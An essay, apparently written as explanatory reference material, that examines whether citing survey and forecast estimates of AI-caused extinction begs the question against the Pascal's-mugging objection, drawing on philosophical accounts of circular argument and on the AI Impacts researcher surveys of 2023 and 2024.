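# Whether citing estimates of AI catastrophe begs the question against the Pascal objection

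## The Pascal objection, the reply from estimates, and the charge against the reply

Some researchers, officials and campaigners hold that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and that people should act now to make this less likely. A common objection, here called the Pascal objection, is that their reasoning is a "Pascal's mugging". In the philosophical story behind the phrase, a stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising him a reward so large that even a minute chance of getting it seems worth the money. Critics say the case for acting on AI catastrophe likewise depends on multiplying a minute or baseless probability by enormous stakes.

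The usual answer to the Pascal objection is to cite estimates of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe (catastrophe estimates, for short). These come from surveys, forecasting tournaments and individual scientists, and many of them are one per cent or higher. According to this answer, the reply from estimates, one per cent is not minute, so the objection fails. Some critics complain that the reply begs the question because it presupposes that the estimates are credible, which they had denied. Whether this complaint, the circularity charge, is fair depends a good deal on what the critics had denied, and they have not all denied the same thing.

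### Expected value, the wager and the mugging

The dispute rests on a rule for making decisions when the outcome is uncertain, which is to choose the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a coin game that costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The player ends up either two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, so with a fair coin the expected value is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2, or fifty cents. Not playing is worth zero, so by this rule the player should play. Philosophers mostly speak of expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome, but the calculation is the same.

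Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, applied this kind of reasoning to belief in God. He argued that believing is the best bet, without trying to prove that God exists. The standard form of the argument has three premises: believing brings an infinite reward if God exists, while every other outcome has finite value; a rational person gives God's existence some probability above zero; and a rational person picks the action with the highest expected utility. If p is the probability that God exists and f is the finite value of believing when there is no God, the expected utility of believing is (∞ × p) + f × (1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero. By this argument, someone who thinks God's existence is as likely as a coin landing heads and someone who gives it one chance in a trillion should both believe, and only a person who puts the probability at exactly zero is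 exempt.

Many philosophers have blamed the infinity for this result, or have pointed out that rival gods could promise infinite rewards for opposite conduct. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) presents a case without infinity. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated exponentiation. With two arrows, 3^^3 is already 7,625,597,484,987. With three, the number is a tower of threes that many levels high, and the stranger's number has four. Yudkowsky was concerned with reasoners that give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. Because a short description can name a colossal number, as the six characters of 3^^^^3 do, the stakes grow far faster than the probability shrinks. A machine that reasoned this way would be constantly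 occupied with tiny differences between absurd possibilities. Yudkowsky, himself among the best-known people to warn of AI catastrophe, offered no solution, but wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay.

Philosophers usually cite the version in Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger payment the next day. Pascal refuses, and he trusts the mugger less as the promised sum rises. The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension, with the power to grant any finite number of happy days, and asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he has this power and will keep his word. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange.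 At Pascal's odds, the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, for a profit of about 99. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and gives up the wallet.

Hardly anyone thinks Pascal should have accepted the mugger's offer. His arithmetic is correct, so the mistake must come before it, and it has several possible sources. One is the order of the conversation. The mugger gets a probability out of Pascal before naming the prize, so if Pascal had given a probability a thousand times lower, the mugger could have offered a thousand times more, and evidence about the probability no longer matters. Another is the probability itself. According to the essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, people can reason tolerably about chances of 1 in 100 and even 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in a billion they are more likely to confuse themselves than to learn anything. Pascal could hardly have told one in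 10 quadrillion from one in 10 trillion by introspection, yet the difference would have multiplied the value of the offer by a thousand. Many people therefore suspect that when a conclusion depends on multiplying a minute probability by a huge prize, something has probably gone wrong, even if they can't say what.

The suspicion also applies easily to human extinction, where the stakes are vast without any appeal to magic. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, moves the scene to a pub, where the mugger shows a descendant of Pascal some academic work on the long-term future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and holds a billion people at a time, some ten quadrillion people could still live. The mugger then says that a secret organisation is preparing a plague, and that the price of one pint would keep open the only factory able to make the vaccine. The descendant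 gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the story about the pint one in a million, so the chance of both is one in a quadrillion. Buying the pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation. Even if he allows a 99% chance that humanity dies out early from some other cause, it still saves a tenth of a life in expectation, which is good value for two pounds. He buys the pint, then learns that he must also consider the survival of the species when he chooses a supermarket.

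Balfour's story is not about AI, and its probabilities are deliberately comic, but it shows why critics fear that, with ten quadrillion future lives at stake, almost any story could justify action. That fear depends on the probability being as small as it is in Balfour's story. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, also called *Pascal's mugging*, notes that a mugging combines very high stakes with very small probabilities, and that people sometimes misapply the name to cases where only the stakes are high. The reply from estimates starts from this distinction.

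### The reply in use

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. Huw Price and Matthew Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected on grounds of ordinary risk management. Price, a philosopher, had helped to run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Connelly, a historian, was then its director. Their rule is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price later reworked the piece under his own name as *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a title that summarises the rule.

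Price bases his threshold for acceptable risk on a rough figure from aviation. Some 100,000 commercial flights take off each day, and if about three a year end in a serious accident, the rate is around one in 10 million flights. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that threatens the species. The burden of proof then falls far more heavily on people who want to set the risk aside. They need something like 99.99999% confidence that the catastrophe won't happen, while people who want the risk taken seriously need to show only that it might exceed one in 10 million. Price doubts that the dismissive critics, experts included, have asked themselves how likely they are to be wrong.

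Taken alone, this principle does not answer the Pascal objection and may even invite it. If the probability required for taking a possibility seriously falls without limit as the stakes rise, we must take the man from the Seventh Dimension seriously too. Price therefore needs his further claim that the probabilities people assign to AI disaster are "very far from tiny". For this he cites a single 2021 survey of people already working on long-term AI risk. Elsewhere he appeals to the standing of the worried scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and to the advice to listen to one's experts.

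Price's model for that advice is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it nearer 1 in 100. The disaster is a good example of the danger of ignoring a warning, but it is a less good model for AI, as Price partly grants. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part that failed and had data on how it behaved, whereas no one has designed the AI system that would cause the catastrophe. Price also acknowledges that there are major figures on both sides of the debate about AI.

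An older and more modest version of the reply comes from Robert Wiblin, a writer in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, argued that the label misses why most people in the field do the work. One of them, he suggested, might believe that there is a 10% chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within a century, that there is a 30% chance that more and earlier work would solve the safety problem, and that five suitable people working on it for their whole careers would add 1% of that 30%. Multiplying these estimates gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, and each member a 0.006% share, or 6 in 100,000. That is small in the way that a voter's or a malaria researcher's chance of success is small, and the effort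 can look worthwhile without an astronomical prize.

Wiblin concludes that a person who believes these numbers is not being mugged. He does not claim that the numbers are right, and his conclusion follows whether or not anyone ought to believe them. He calls it entirely reasonable to find them far too optimistic, and asks only that critics argue about them with evidence. Readers replied under the post that the Pascal objection did have a real target, and one quoted a magazine profile of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the dialogue. According to the profile, he had reasoned that if a future of trillions of digital minds had even a 1% chance of coming about, lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in 100 quintillion would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present lives. The answer in the thread was that some people had argued this way, but that it was neither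 the main reason for working on AI safety nor the best one.

Others have proposed a threshold below which a probability counts as "minute", often one in a million. Airliners carry a second engine and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, although the chance that a failed engine brings down any particular flight is below that threshold. In an electorate of more than ten million, a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote may also be below it. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, although the chance of such an impact in a given century is perhaps one in a million to one in ten million. Few people would say that pilots or astronomers have fallen for Pascal's mugging. On this argument, if a one-in-a-million risk can deserve attention, a one-in-a-hundred risk certainly can, and a sceptic who divides the usual estimates for AI by a thousand is still left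 with a risk worth some attention.

The comparison refutes the view that all small probabilities can be ignored, but it combines two kinds of number. The figures for engines, elections and asteroids are based on accident records, vote counts and orbits. They are robust probabilities, meaning that they rest on enough evidence that new information is unlikely to change them much. Someone can accept all these examples and still ask whether "one in a hundred" for AI catastrophe is the same kind of measurement.

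### The premise under attack

Set out in steps, the reply from estimates runs like this:

1. The case for acting on AI catastrophe is a Pascal's mugging only if the probability of the catastrophe is minute.
2. Experts and forecasters have put that probability at one per cent or more.
3. Their estimates deserve credence.
4. So the probability is not minute.
5. So the case for acting is not a Pascal's mugging.

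The second step is a matter of record, though people disagree somewhat about what respondents to each survey were asked. The circularity charge is against the third step, which people who give the reply seldom state.

Someone may raise the Pascal objection because she thinks the probability of AI catastrophe is baseless. She already knows that worried people give high estimates, and that is her complaint. Their estimates count as evidence for her only if she grants that they can judge such a probability, and it is hard to see why she should. No one has ever observed an AI catastrophe, so no forecaster has a record of predicting them well. Skill at building AI systems is not obviously skill at foreseeing what those systems will do to civilisation. She could trust the worried people for the quality of their arguments about AI only if she already accepted those arguments, and she rejects them.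 Citing the estimates therefore gives her no reason that doesn't depend on already accepting the conclusion.

Theologians of Pascal's day, if polled, would have put the probability of God's existence far above one per cent. An atheist who thinks the wager depends on a baseless probability would learn from the poll what theologians believe but would be no closer to accepting the wager. The same can be said of Price's survey, since its respondents had chosen to work on AI risk before anyone asked them how large it was.

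A defender can point out how little credence the third step requires. Suppose the forecasters say 5%, and a reader gives only one chance in a thousand that they know what they are talking about and assumes the risk is zero if they don't. Her own probability should then be one in 20,000, five hundred times Price's bar. But Bostrom's mugger argues in a similar way. He reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible, asks him for some number above zero, and builds on whatever he gets. The forecasters have far better credentials than the mugger, but the dispute is over how much those credentials are worth on this question.

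### Three objectors

The charge sounds strong in that reader's case because of her particular beliefs. Other people raise the Pascal objection for other reasons, and the reply applies differently to each of them.

An objector about size accepts that people can estimate the probability but holds that it is minute. After looking into the question, she might put it at one in a billion and conclude that nobody should reorganise research policy around that. Since she and the forecasters are estimating the same probability, their different estimates could at least lead her to reconsider.

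An objector about credibility argues that nobody is in a position to put a number on the risk, and that the average of a thousand guesses is still a guess. She does not claim that the risk is low. Some AI researchers have taken a position close to hers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to using speculative poll results to judge how dangerous AI is. Philosophers distinguish her objection from the objection about the size of the probability. Writing on Pascal's original wager, Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson treat extremely low probabilities as one problem for it and imprecise or undefined probabilities as others. The credibility objector rejects the third step of the reply, so repeating the second step does not answer her.

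Someone who objects to the argument's form does not dispute the estimates, whether they are one per cent or ten. She replies that if the argument would work just as well at one in a quadrillion, its conclusion does not depend on the estimate. She objects to the way the argument combines probability and stakes, so she rejects the first step. She may also suspect that the reply uses the wrong probability, since the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is different from the chance that a given action prevents it. A survey could put the danger at fifty per cent without answering either objection.

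## What it is to beg the question, and whether the reply does

People often accuse an opponent of begging the question when she has only assumed something they dispute. By that standard, the reply from estimates begs the question, because it assumes that the estimates deserve credence. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, but they disagree about what, and on some of their accounts the reply begs the question against one objector but not another.

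The phrase "begging the question" comes from formal debate. Aristotle wrote about contests in which a questioner tried to refute a person's thesis using that person's own answers (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Fallacies*). John Martin Fischer and Garrett Pendergraft (2013), in *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?*, quote the logician Douglas Walton on how the phrase came into English through a Latin version of Aristotle's Greek. An arguer who asks his opponent to grant the disputed point is begging for what he should have argued for.

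*Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola 2009) quotes a passage in which Aristotle also describes the fault without mentioning debate. He says that we know some things, such as first principles, through themselves, and other things only through something else. A person begs the question when he tries to prove a claim of the second kind by means of itself. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately gave the example of someone who argues that unlimited freedom of speech must be good for the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone be perfectly free to express his opinions. The conclusion follows from the premise and may well be true, but the premise only restates it, so someone who doubted the conclusion has gained no reason to believe it. For this reason the encyclopedia treats begging the question as an epistemic fault, a failure to give grounds for belief,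 rather than an error of logic.

### How a premise can depend on its conclusion

In disputed cases, the premise and the conclusion are usually different claims, and it is hard to say when the premise depends on the conclusion in a way that spoils the argument. The philosopher John Biro developed what Ritola calls the objective account, on which an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises without first being justified in believing the conclusion. On this account, it makes no difference who is arguing or what they believe.

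In Ritola's example, people know that they live in one of two worlds. In one, a demon makes their ordinary sources of belief untrustworthy, and in the other, God makes them sound. One of them argues that there is a God, since he clearly and distinctly perceives that there is. He can't trust this perception unless he already knows that he is in God's world, which is what he wants to prove. Recalling that his clear perceptions have turned out true in the past doesn't help, because he can trust his memory only in God's world too.

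On the subjective account, developed by David Sanford and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whether an argument begs the question depends on how someone actually came by her beliefs. In Sinnott-Armstrong's version, it does so if her belief in the premise depends on her belief in the conclusion, or on her reasons for believing the conclusion. The same words can therefore beg the question on one occasion and not on another. Suppose a man argues that Jones is a bachelor because Jones is a man who has never married. If he learned about Jones from the municipal registers, his argument does not beg the question. But if he decided long ago that Jones looked like a bachelor, inferred that Jones had never married, and then forgot where the idea came from, he is arguing in a circle without noticing.

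In another of Ritola's examples, a bank manager asks a loan applicant for a credit reference. He says that Mrs Smith will vouch for him. The manager doesn't know Mrs Smith and asks how she can tell that Mrs Smith is trustworthy. The applicant assures her that Mrs Smith is. Nothing is wrong here on the objective account, because the manager could find out about Mrs Smith without relying on the applicant, perhaps by telephoning another bank. But if she trusts the applicant because Mrs Smith vouches for him, and trusts Mrs Smith because the applicant vouches for her, she has learned nothing about either of them.

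The reply from estimates can beg the question in the same way, because its defender needs a reason to trust the estimators. If she trusts them because they have understood how dangerous AI is, she repeats the careless manager's mistake and assumes what the estimates are meant to support. She avoids this mistake if she trusts them because they have judged other matters well, though that evidence may be weak.

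Ritola thinks philosophers need both accounts. The subjective one is vague about which kinds of dependence are objectionable, but it covers bad habits of reasoning that the objective one misses. He imagines someone who is convinced that a government follows a certain policy. When a disclosure suggests otherwise, this person infers from his conviction that the disclosure is false. He rejects later disclosures because he thinks the earlier ones were false, and he comes to treat the supposed falsity of them all as evidence that the government follows the policy. People can treat forecasts the same way. Someone might dismiss every low estimate of the risk from AI, assuming that its author can't have understood the problem, and then point out how well the remaining estimates agree.

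### Whose reasons count

Larry Wright, in a critical thinking textbook that Fischer and Pendergraft quote, says that an arguer begs the question if nobody in the context would accept his reasons without already accepting the conclusion. This captures the feeling of unfairness behind the accusation, but it makes the fault depend on the audience. In a room full of people who believe that the Earth is flat, nobody will accept a photograph from orbit as genuine unless he has already changed his mind about the Earth. It would be odd to conclude that citing the photograph begs the question.

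Fischer and Pendergraft object to Wright's approach because it makes a matter of evidence depend on the psychology of particular people. They were defending an argument about free will, which concludes that nobody could ever act otherwise if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Critics had complained that one of its key premises, that people can only add to the past as it actually was, begs the question. On Fischer and Pendergraft's own test, an argument begs the question if and only if the person offering it has no reason to accept the relevant premise apart from already accepting the conclusion. The reason need not be decisive, but it must make the premise plausible.

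They also caution that a numbered list of premises and a conclusion only stands in for an argument, and that the full argument includes whatever the proponent can say in defence of the premises. Two people can therefore give the same list, and only one of them may be begging the question. The reply from estimates is a list of this kind, so its five steps alone don't show whether it begs the question. Much depends on how its defender supports step 3, the claim that the estimates deserve credence.

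The test can also be made stricter. The philosopher G. E. Moore offered to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands. Fischer and Pendergraft think that Moore did not beg the question, since he could see and feel his hands and so had a reason for his premise. Many philosophers disagree, and for them Fischer and Pendergraft suggest requiring a contrastive reason, meaning one that also counts against the possibility the doubter has in mind. Moore had no such reason, because he would have had exactly the same sensations if he had been a brain in a vat.

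Fischer and Pendergraft leave open what it takes to beg the question against a particular audience, as opposed to begging it in general. Sgaravatti's *Petitio Principii* (2013) is useful here because it makes circularity relative to a person's evidence. He distinguishes having evidence for a claim from having a justified belief in it, which requires basing the belief on the evidence. Without this distinction, he argues, every valid argument is in danger of counting as circular, since evidence that supports the premises also supports whatever follows from them. On his definition, an argument is circular for someone if, given her evidence, she could not have a justified belief in the premises without having a justified belief in the conclusion. An argument that is circular for her can therefore become a good one when she gets new evidence.

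In one of his examples, a spectator sees Jones kick a football between the white posts, infers that Jones has scored, and infers from the goal that a match is in progress. But the kick is a goal only if a match is in progress. If the players are rehearsing a scene for a film, nobody has scored. The spectator has used the goal to establish that a match is in progress, which she had to assume in order to call the kick a goal.

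### Disagreement, falsehood and irrelevance

None of these accounts makes it a fault merely to use a premise that the opponent denies. In a passage quoted in the essay *Begging the Question*, the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan complained that many people call a proposition question-begging as soon as they see what would follow if it were established. He suspected that this "opponent fallacy" was more common than begging the question itself.

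The looser test is too broad, because it would count every valid argument against a determined opponent as begging the question. If an argument's premises entail its conclusion, anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise or contradict herself. The test is tempting because it resembles good advice about persuasion. LibreTexts' *Begging the Question*, a chapter of an online textbook, advises that to convince someone we must use premises that she accepts. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm, accused of arguing in a circle or of begging the question, is supposed to have replied that he seemed to stand accused of "affirming the antecedent", a valid form of inference.

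Ritola gives a more ordinary example: all pieces of metal expand when heated, this is a piece of metal, so this piece will expand when heated. Someone who denies that this piece will expand has to deny the general law. But scientists have reasons for the law that don't involve this piece, so the argument does not beg the question against her. Either she is wrong about the law, or she knows something about metals that the scientists don't.

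Arthur Fine charged that a popular argument for scientific realism, that only realism can explain why science works so well in practice, begs the question. In *Does Scientific Realism Beg the Question?*, Gorham answers that the argument doesn't beg the question on any plausible reading of the fault, and that Fine has himself committed De Morgan's opponent fallacy. The charge that the reply from estimates is circular could go wrong in the same way. An objector who rejects step 3 has so far only disagreed with it. To support the charge, she must also show that the defender has no independent reason for step 3, or at least has given her none.

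Begging the question is also different from using a false premise. Richard Robinson argued in 1971 that the only proper complaints about an argument are that its conclusion doesn't follow or that its premises are not acceptable as true, and that begging the question is neither. Most philosophers still treat it as a proper complaint, and an example of Sinnott-Armstrong's suggests why. A lawyer presents strong evidence that his client is innocent, then closes by saying that she is innocent because she is. What he says may be true, and he may have excellent grounds for believing it, but his closing argument adds nothing to those grounds. An argument that relied on forecasters having correctly predicted several past AI catastrophes would fail because that premise is false, but it would not be circular.

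An argument that may be sound but proves something irrelevant commits a different fallacy, called *ignoratio elenchi*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone hears that Calgary is the fastest-growing city in Canada and replies by proving that it is not the biggest. His reply doesn't beg the question, since it may rest on an accurate census, but it also doesn't contradict the original claim.

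### Reasons that the audience has but does not use

Lippert-Rasmussen (2001), in *Are Question-Begging Arguments Necessarily Unreasonable?*, argued that an argument can beg the question and still be reasonable when its audience already has independent reasons for a premise but fails to think of them. Ritola describes and criticises his case in *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002).

A man believes that Smith is in neither the dining hall nor the library. A friend argues that Smith is in one or the other and is not in the library, so he must be in the dining hall. The man would accept that Smith is in one of the two rooms only if he already accepted that Smith is in the dining hall, so the argument seems to beg the question against him. But suppose his belief about the dining hall comes from unreliable witnesses, and he has forgotten that Smith told him yesterday he would spend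 the whole day going back and forth between the two rooms. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that the man can then reasonably accept the argument. His conditions are that the man has reasons for the premises that are independent of the conclusion, that he isn't relying on those reasons, and that his actual reasons for rejecting the conclusion are bad.

Ritola answers that having a reason to believe something is not the same as being justified in believing it. The man isn't justified until he remembers what Smith said and draws the inference from it. The friend's argument contributes little, since all the support comes from a conversation it never mentions. Ritola also worries that the defence would make any fallacy reasonable if the listener happened to have good, unused grounds for its conclusion. McKeon's account in *Statements of inference and begging the question* supports Ritola here. On his view,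 an argument begs the question if it fails to state an inference that the arguer or the person addressed can perform given what they explicitly believe.

An objector could easily be in this position. Suppose she relies on a group of forecasters for the risk of war and epidemics but dismisses their figure for AI because a colleague laughed at it. By Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, the reply from estimates would be reasonable even if it begged the question against her. Ritola's criticism seems right to me to the extent that the figure alone has not persuaded her for any good reason.

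The defender would do better to remind the objector of forecasts she already trusts. She could then reason from them herself, and she might still decide that success in forecasting epidemics is little reason to trust forecasts about AI.

### The reply against each objector

According to step 3 of the reply, the estimates deserve credence, which can mean two things. If it means that the estimates are roughly correct, the reply begs the question against everybody. To say that estimates of one per cent or more are roughly correct is just to say that the probability is around one per cent or more, which is step 4. The defender has to mean something weaker, such as that the estimators' judgement on this subject carries some weight. The table uses this weaker sense and shows whether the reply begs the question on each account.

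| Account | Objector about size | Objector about credibility | Objector about form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle: the claim proved by means of itself | No | No | No |
| Objective account | No | Only if nobody could justify trust in the estimators without first establishing the danger | No |
| Subjective account | Depends on why the defender trusts the estimators | Depends on why the defender trusts the estimators | Depends on why the defender accepts step 1 |
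| Wright: what people in the context would accept | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proponent's independent reason | No, if the defender has one | No, if the defender has one | No, if the defender has one |
| Proponent's contrastive reason | Probably not | Yes, unless the reason bears on this kind of forecast | No |
| Circularity relative to the objector's evidence | No | Yes, until she has evidence of the estimators' competence | No |

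The objector about size has the weakest case for the circularity charge. Having estimated the probability herself, she can judge whether the forecasters are good at estimating it before she decides whether to accept their answer. If she decides they are not, she thinks step 3 is false, and she and the defender have an ordinary disagreement about evidence.

The defender's own reasoning can still be circular, so the subjective account gives no fixed answer. A rough check is to ask whether she would have trusted the same panel if it had put the risk at one in a billion. If she would have looked for another panel, her trust in this one probably depends on its agreeing with her.

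An objector who asserts without argument that the probability is tiny can also be accused of begging the question, because the defender denies that it is tiny. If she also dismisses every forecaster who gives a higher figure because the figure is too high, she is reasoning like the man who could not believe any disclosure about his government.

The accounts give different verdicts on the reply to the objector who questions credibility. People sometimes answer her that many experts have put a number on the risk. This is the same mistake the spectator makes at the football ground. Those numbers count as estimates of the probability only if the experts were in a position to estimate it, which she denies.

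A more careful defender will offer some reason for trusting the estimators, perhaps their record on other questions or their knowledge of AI systems. By Fischer and Pendergraft's basic test, even a modest reason is enough to clear her of begging the question in general. The stricter test is harder to pass, because this objector worries that people can be well informed about AI, and good at forecasting ordinary events, and still have no idea how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is. We would expect such people to have a good record on elections, so that record doesn't count against the worry. The defender needs evidence that bears on forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes, or an argument that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to them.

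Sgaravatti's account explains why the objector can feel cheated even when the defender is reasoning properly. The defender may know of evidence for the estimators' competence that the objector has never seen. Without it, she may be able to justify believing step 3 only by first becoming convinced of the danger and then noticing that the estimators agree. The reply is then circular for her but not for the defender, who can fix this by showing her the evidence.

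On the objective account she has to claim more. If she is right that nobody can estimate the probability, step 3 is false, but that doesn't make the reply circular. It would be circular only if the only way to check the estimators were to work out the probability of catastrophe and compare their figures with it. There seem to be other ways, since one can at least examine how they reached their figures and how accurate their other estimates have been. The estimators might fail these checks, but nobody has to believe in the danger before carrying them out.

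In *The Last Word*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel says that the charge of begging the question implies that there is an alternative, which is to examine the reasons for and against a claim while suspending judgement about it. He was discussing challenges to reason itself, where he thought no such alternative exists because any examination already uses reason. Forecasters' competence can be examined without assuming it, so the objector can fairly ask the defender to argue for it that way. In return, the objector should be able to say what sort of evidence would change her mind. If she would reject any evidence, the defender cannot satisfy her, just as the scientists could not satisfy the person who denied the law about metals.

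The objector about form can grant step 3 and everything the surveys report, because she disputes step 1, the claim that only a minute probability makes the case a mugging. Many people who give the reply never mention step 1. They cite the estimates, conclude that the probability is not minute, and stop. Against her this is *ignoratio elenchi*, proving something other than the point in dispute, because she made no claim about the size of the probability.

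If the defender states step 1, she may instead be treating an open question about what a word means as settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of begging the question like this. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether capital punishment is murder. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering people has assumed an answer to the disputed question. The defender does something similar if she assumes that an argument is a mugging only if it relies on minute probabilities.

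However, she does have an independent reason, which is that the Effective Altruism Forum's definition of a mugging requires a very small probability. A person can accept that definition without having any opinion about AI, so on most of the accounts she doesn't beg the question. But her point is only about the word "mugging", and the objector can stop using that word and still object to the argument.

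## What the surveys and forecasts asked and found

The second step of the reply from estimates is that experts and forecasters put the probability at one per cent or more. This is mostly true, although the group with the best forecasting records gave a typical figure below that. A survey establishes only what numbers particular people gave when asked a particular question in a particular year. The reply also depends on those numbers tracking the risk, meaning that they would have been lower if the danger were smaller, and the answers alone can't show that.

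### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most familiar figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%.

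Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general question was how likely future AI advances were to cause this. Another was how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause it, and a third set a limit of 100 years. Separately, respondents imagined that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% among long-run results ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst.

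| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The outcome is extremely bad, assuming machines that outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The second row should be no higher than the first. If people lose control of AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused their extinction, so the narrower event can't be more probable. Yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, and the narrower version also had the higher mean in 2022, at 20.5% against 15.7%, in much smaller samples. The narrower wording probably makes the disaster easier to believe by describing how it would happen. As a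 result, people can correctly cite this survey for either 5% or 10%.

The question also included "disempowerment", so someone who expected humanity to survive under the permanent control of machines would count that towards her answer. The figures therefore don't show how likely the respondents thought it was that everyone would die.

Scientific American criticized the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, that half of the respondents had considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. That is a fair answer to the charge that the whole questionnaire was about doom, but it doesn't resolve the oddity in the table.

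### Who answered, and how much they had thought about it

A 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but any conclusion about the researchers who didn't reply requires further assumptions. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They make up roughly 9% of the researchers the invitation reached.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that any greater willingness among alarmed researchers to take part had little effect on the results. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the group paid respondents $50 each, which should attract people with no particular interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues also compared samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.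 Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average, but among those who replied, industry and academia had the same median of 5%.

The median answer was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their answers are the best evidence because these respondents are unlikely to be campaigners.

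This clears the survey of one suspicion at some cost to the reply from estimates. The lowest option on the scale came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and the people who chose it or the option above it gave the same typical answer as the whole group. They are experts on AI, but many of them must have been recording a first impression of its dangers. If the 5% came from their expertise, it did so without much deliberation. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave a higher median, 9%, though Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about a danger because it already worries them. (Another table in their paper makes the gap look far larger, with 71% of the more thoughtful group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. A later table gives what appears to be the same group a median of 5% on the same question, and both can't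 be right.)

AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. It values them partly because they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The forecasts can refute that claim even if they are inaccurate, as long as the researchers gave them sincerely. Using the same forecasts to answer the Pascal objection requires more than sincerity.

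### Means, medians and the 2024 round

On the general wording, the mean was more than three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. For example, if 90 researchers out of 100 said zero and the other ten said 50%, the mean would be 5% and the median zero. The actual median would still be 5% if every respondent below it had answered one in a billion, so we can't tell from it whether the less worried half thought the risk was small or minute.

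The ordinary mean is also not the only way to combine probabilities. Suppose one person says 10% and another says one in a billion. The ordinary mean is about 5%, but the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is one in 100,000. Someone whose objection is about the size of the probability may reasonably ask why 5% represents the pair better than one in 100,000. The survey can't settle this, because whoever summarises the results chooses the average.

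A median can also jump when opinion has barely changed. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, heard back from 10% and analysed 1,580 responses. On the general wording, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

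The median probably moved between 5% and 10% because people answer in round numbers. AI Impacts calculated that if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question in 2023 had been among the least worried, the true median would have been the answer now at the 45th percentile, which was still 5%. A large block of respondents had evidently written exactly 5%. With blocks at 5% and 10%, the median moves from one to the other when a few people in the middle do. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In the 2024 round, with the three wordings combined, 51% did, and 26% gave at least 25%. The medians did double, but it is misleading to say that the typical AI researcher's estimate has doubled, because a small shift in answers could produce the same change.

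The newer survey's authors think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the venues from which the sample came. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, and predate all the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

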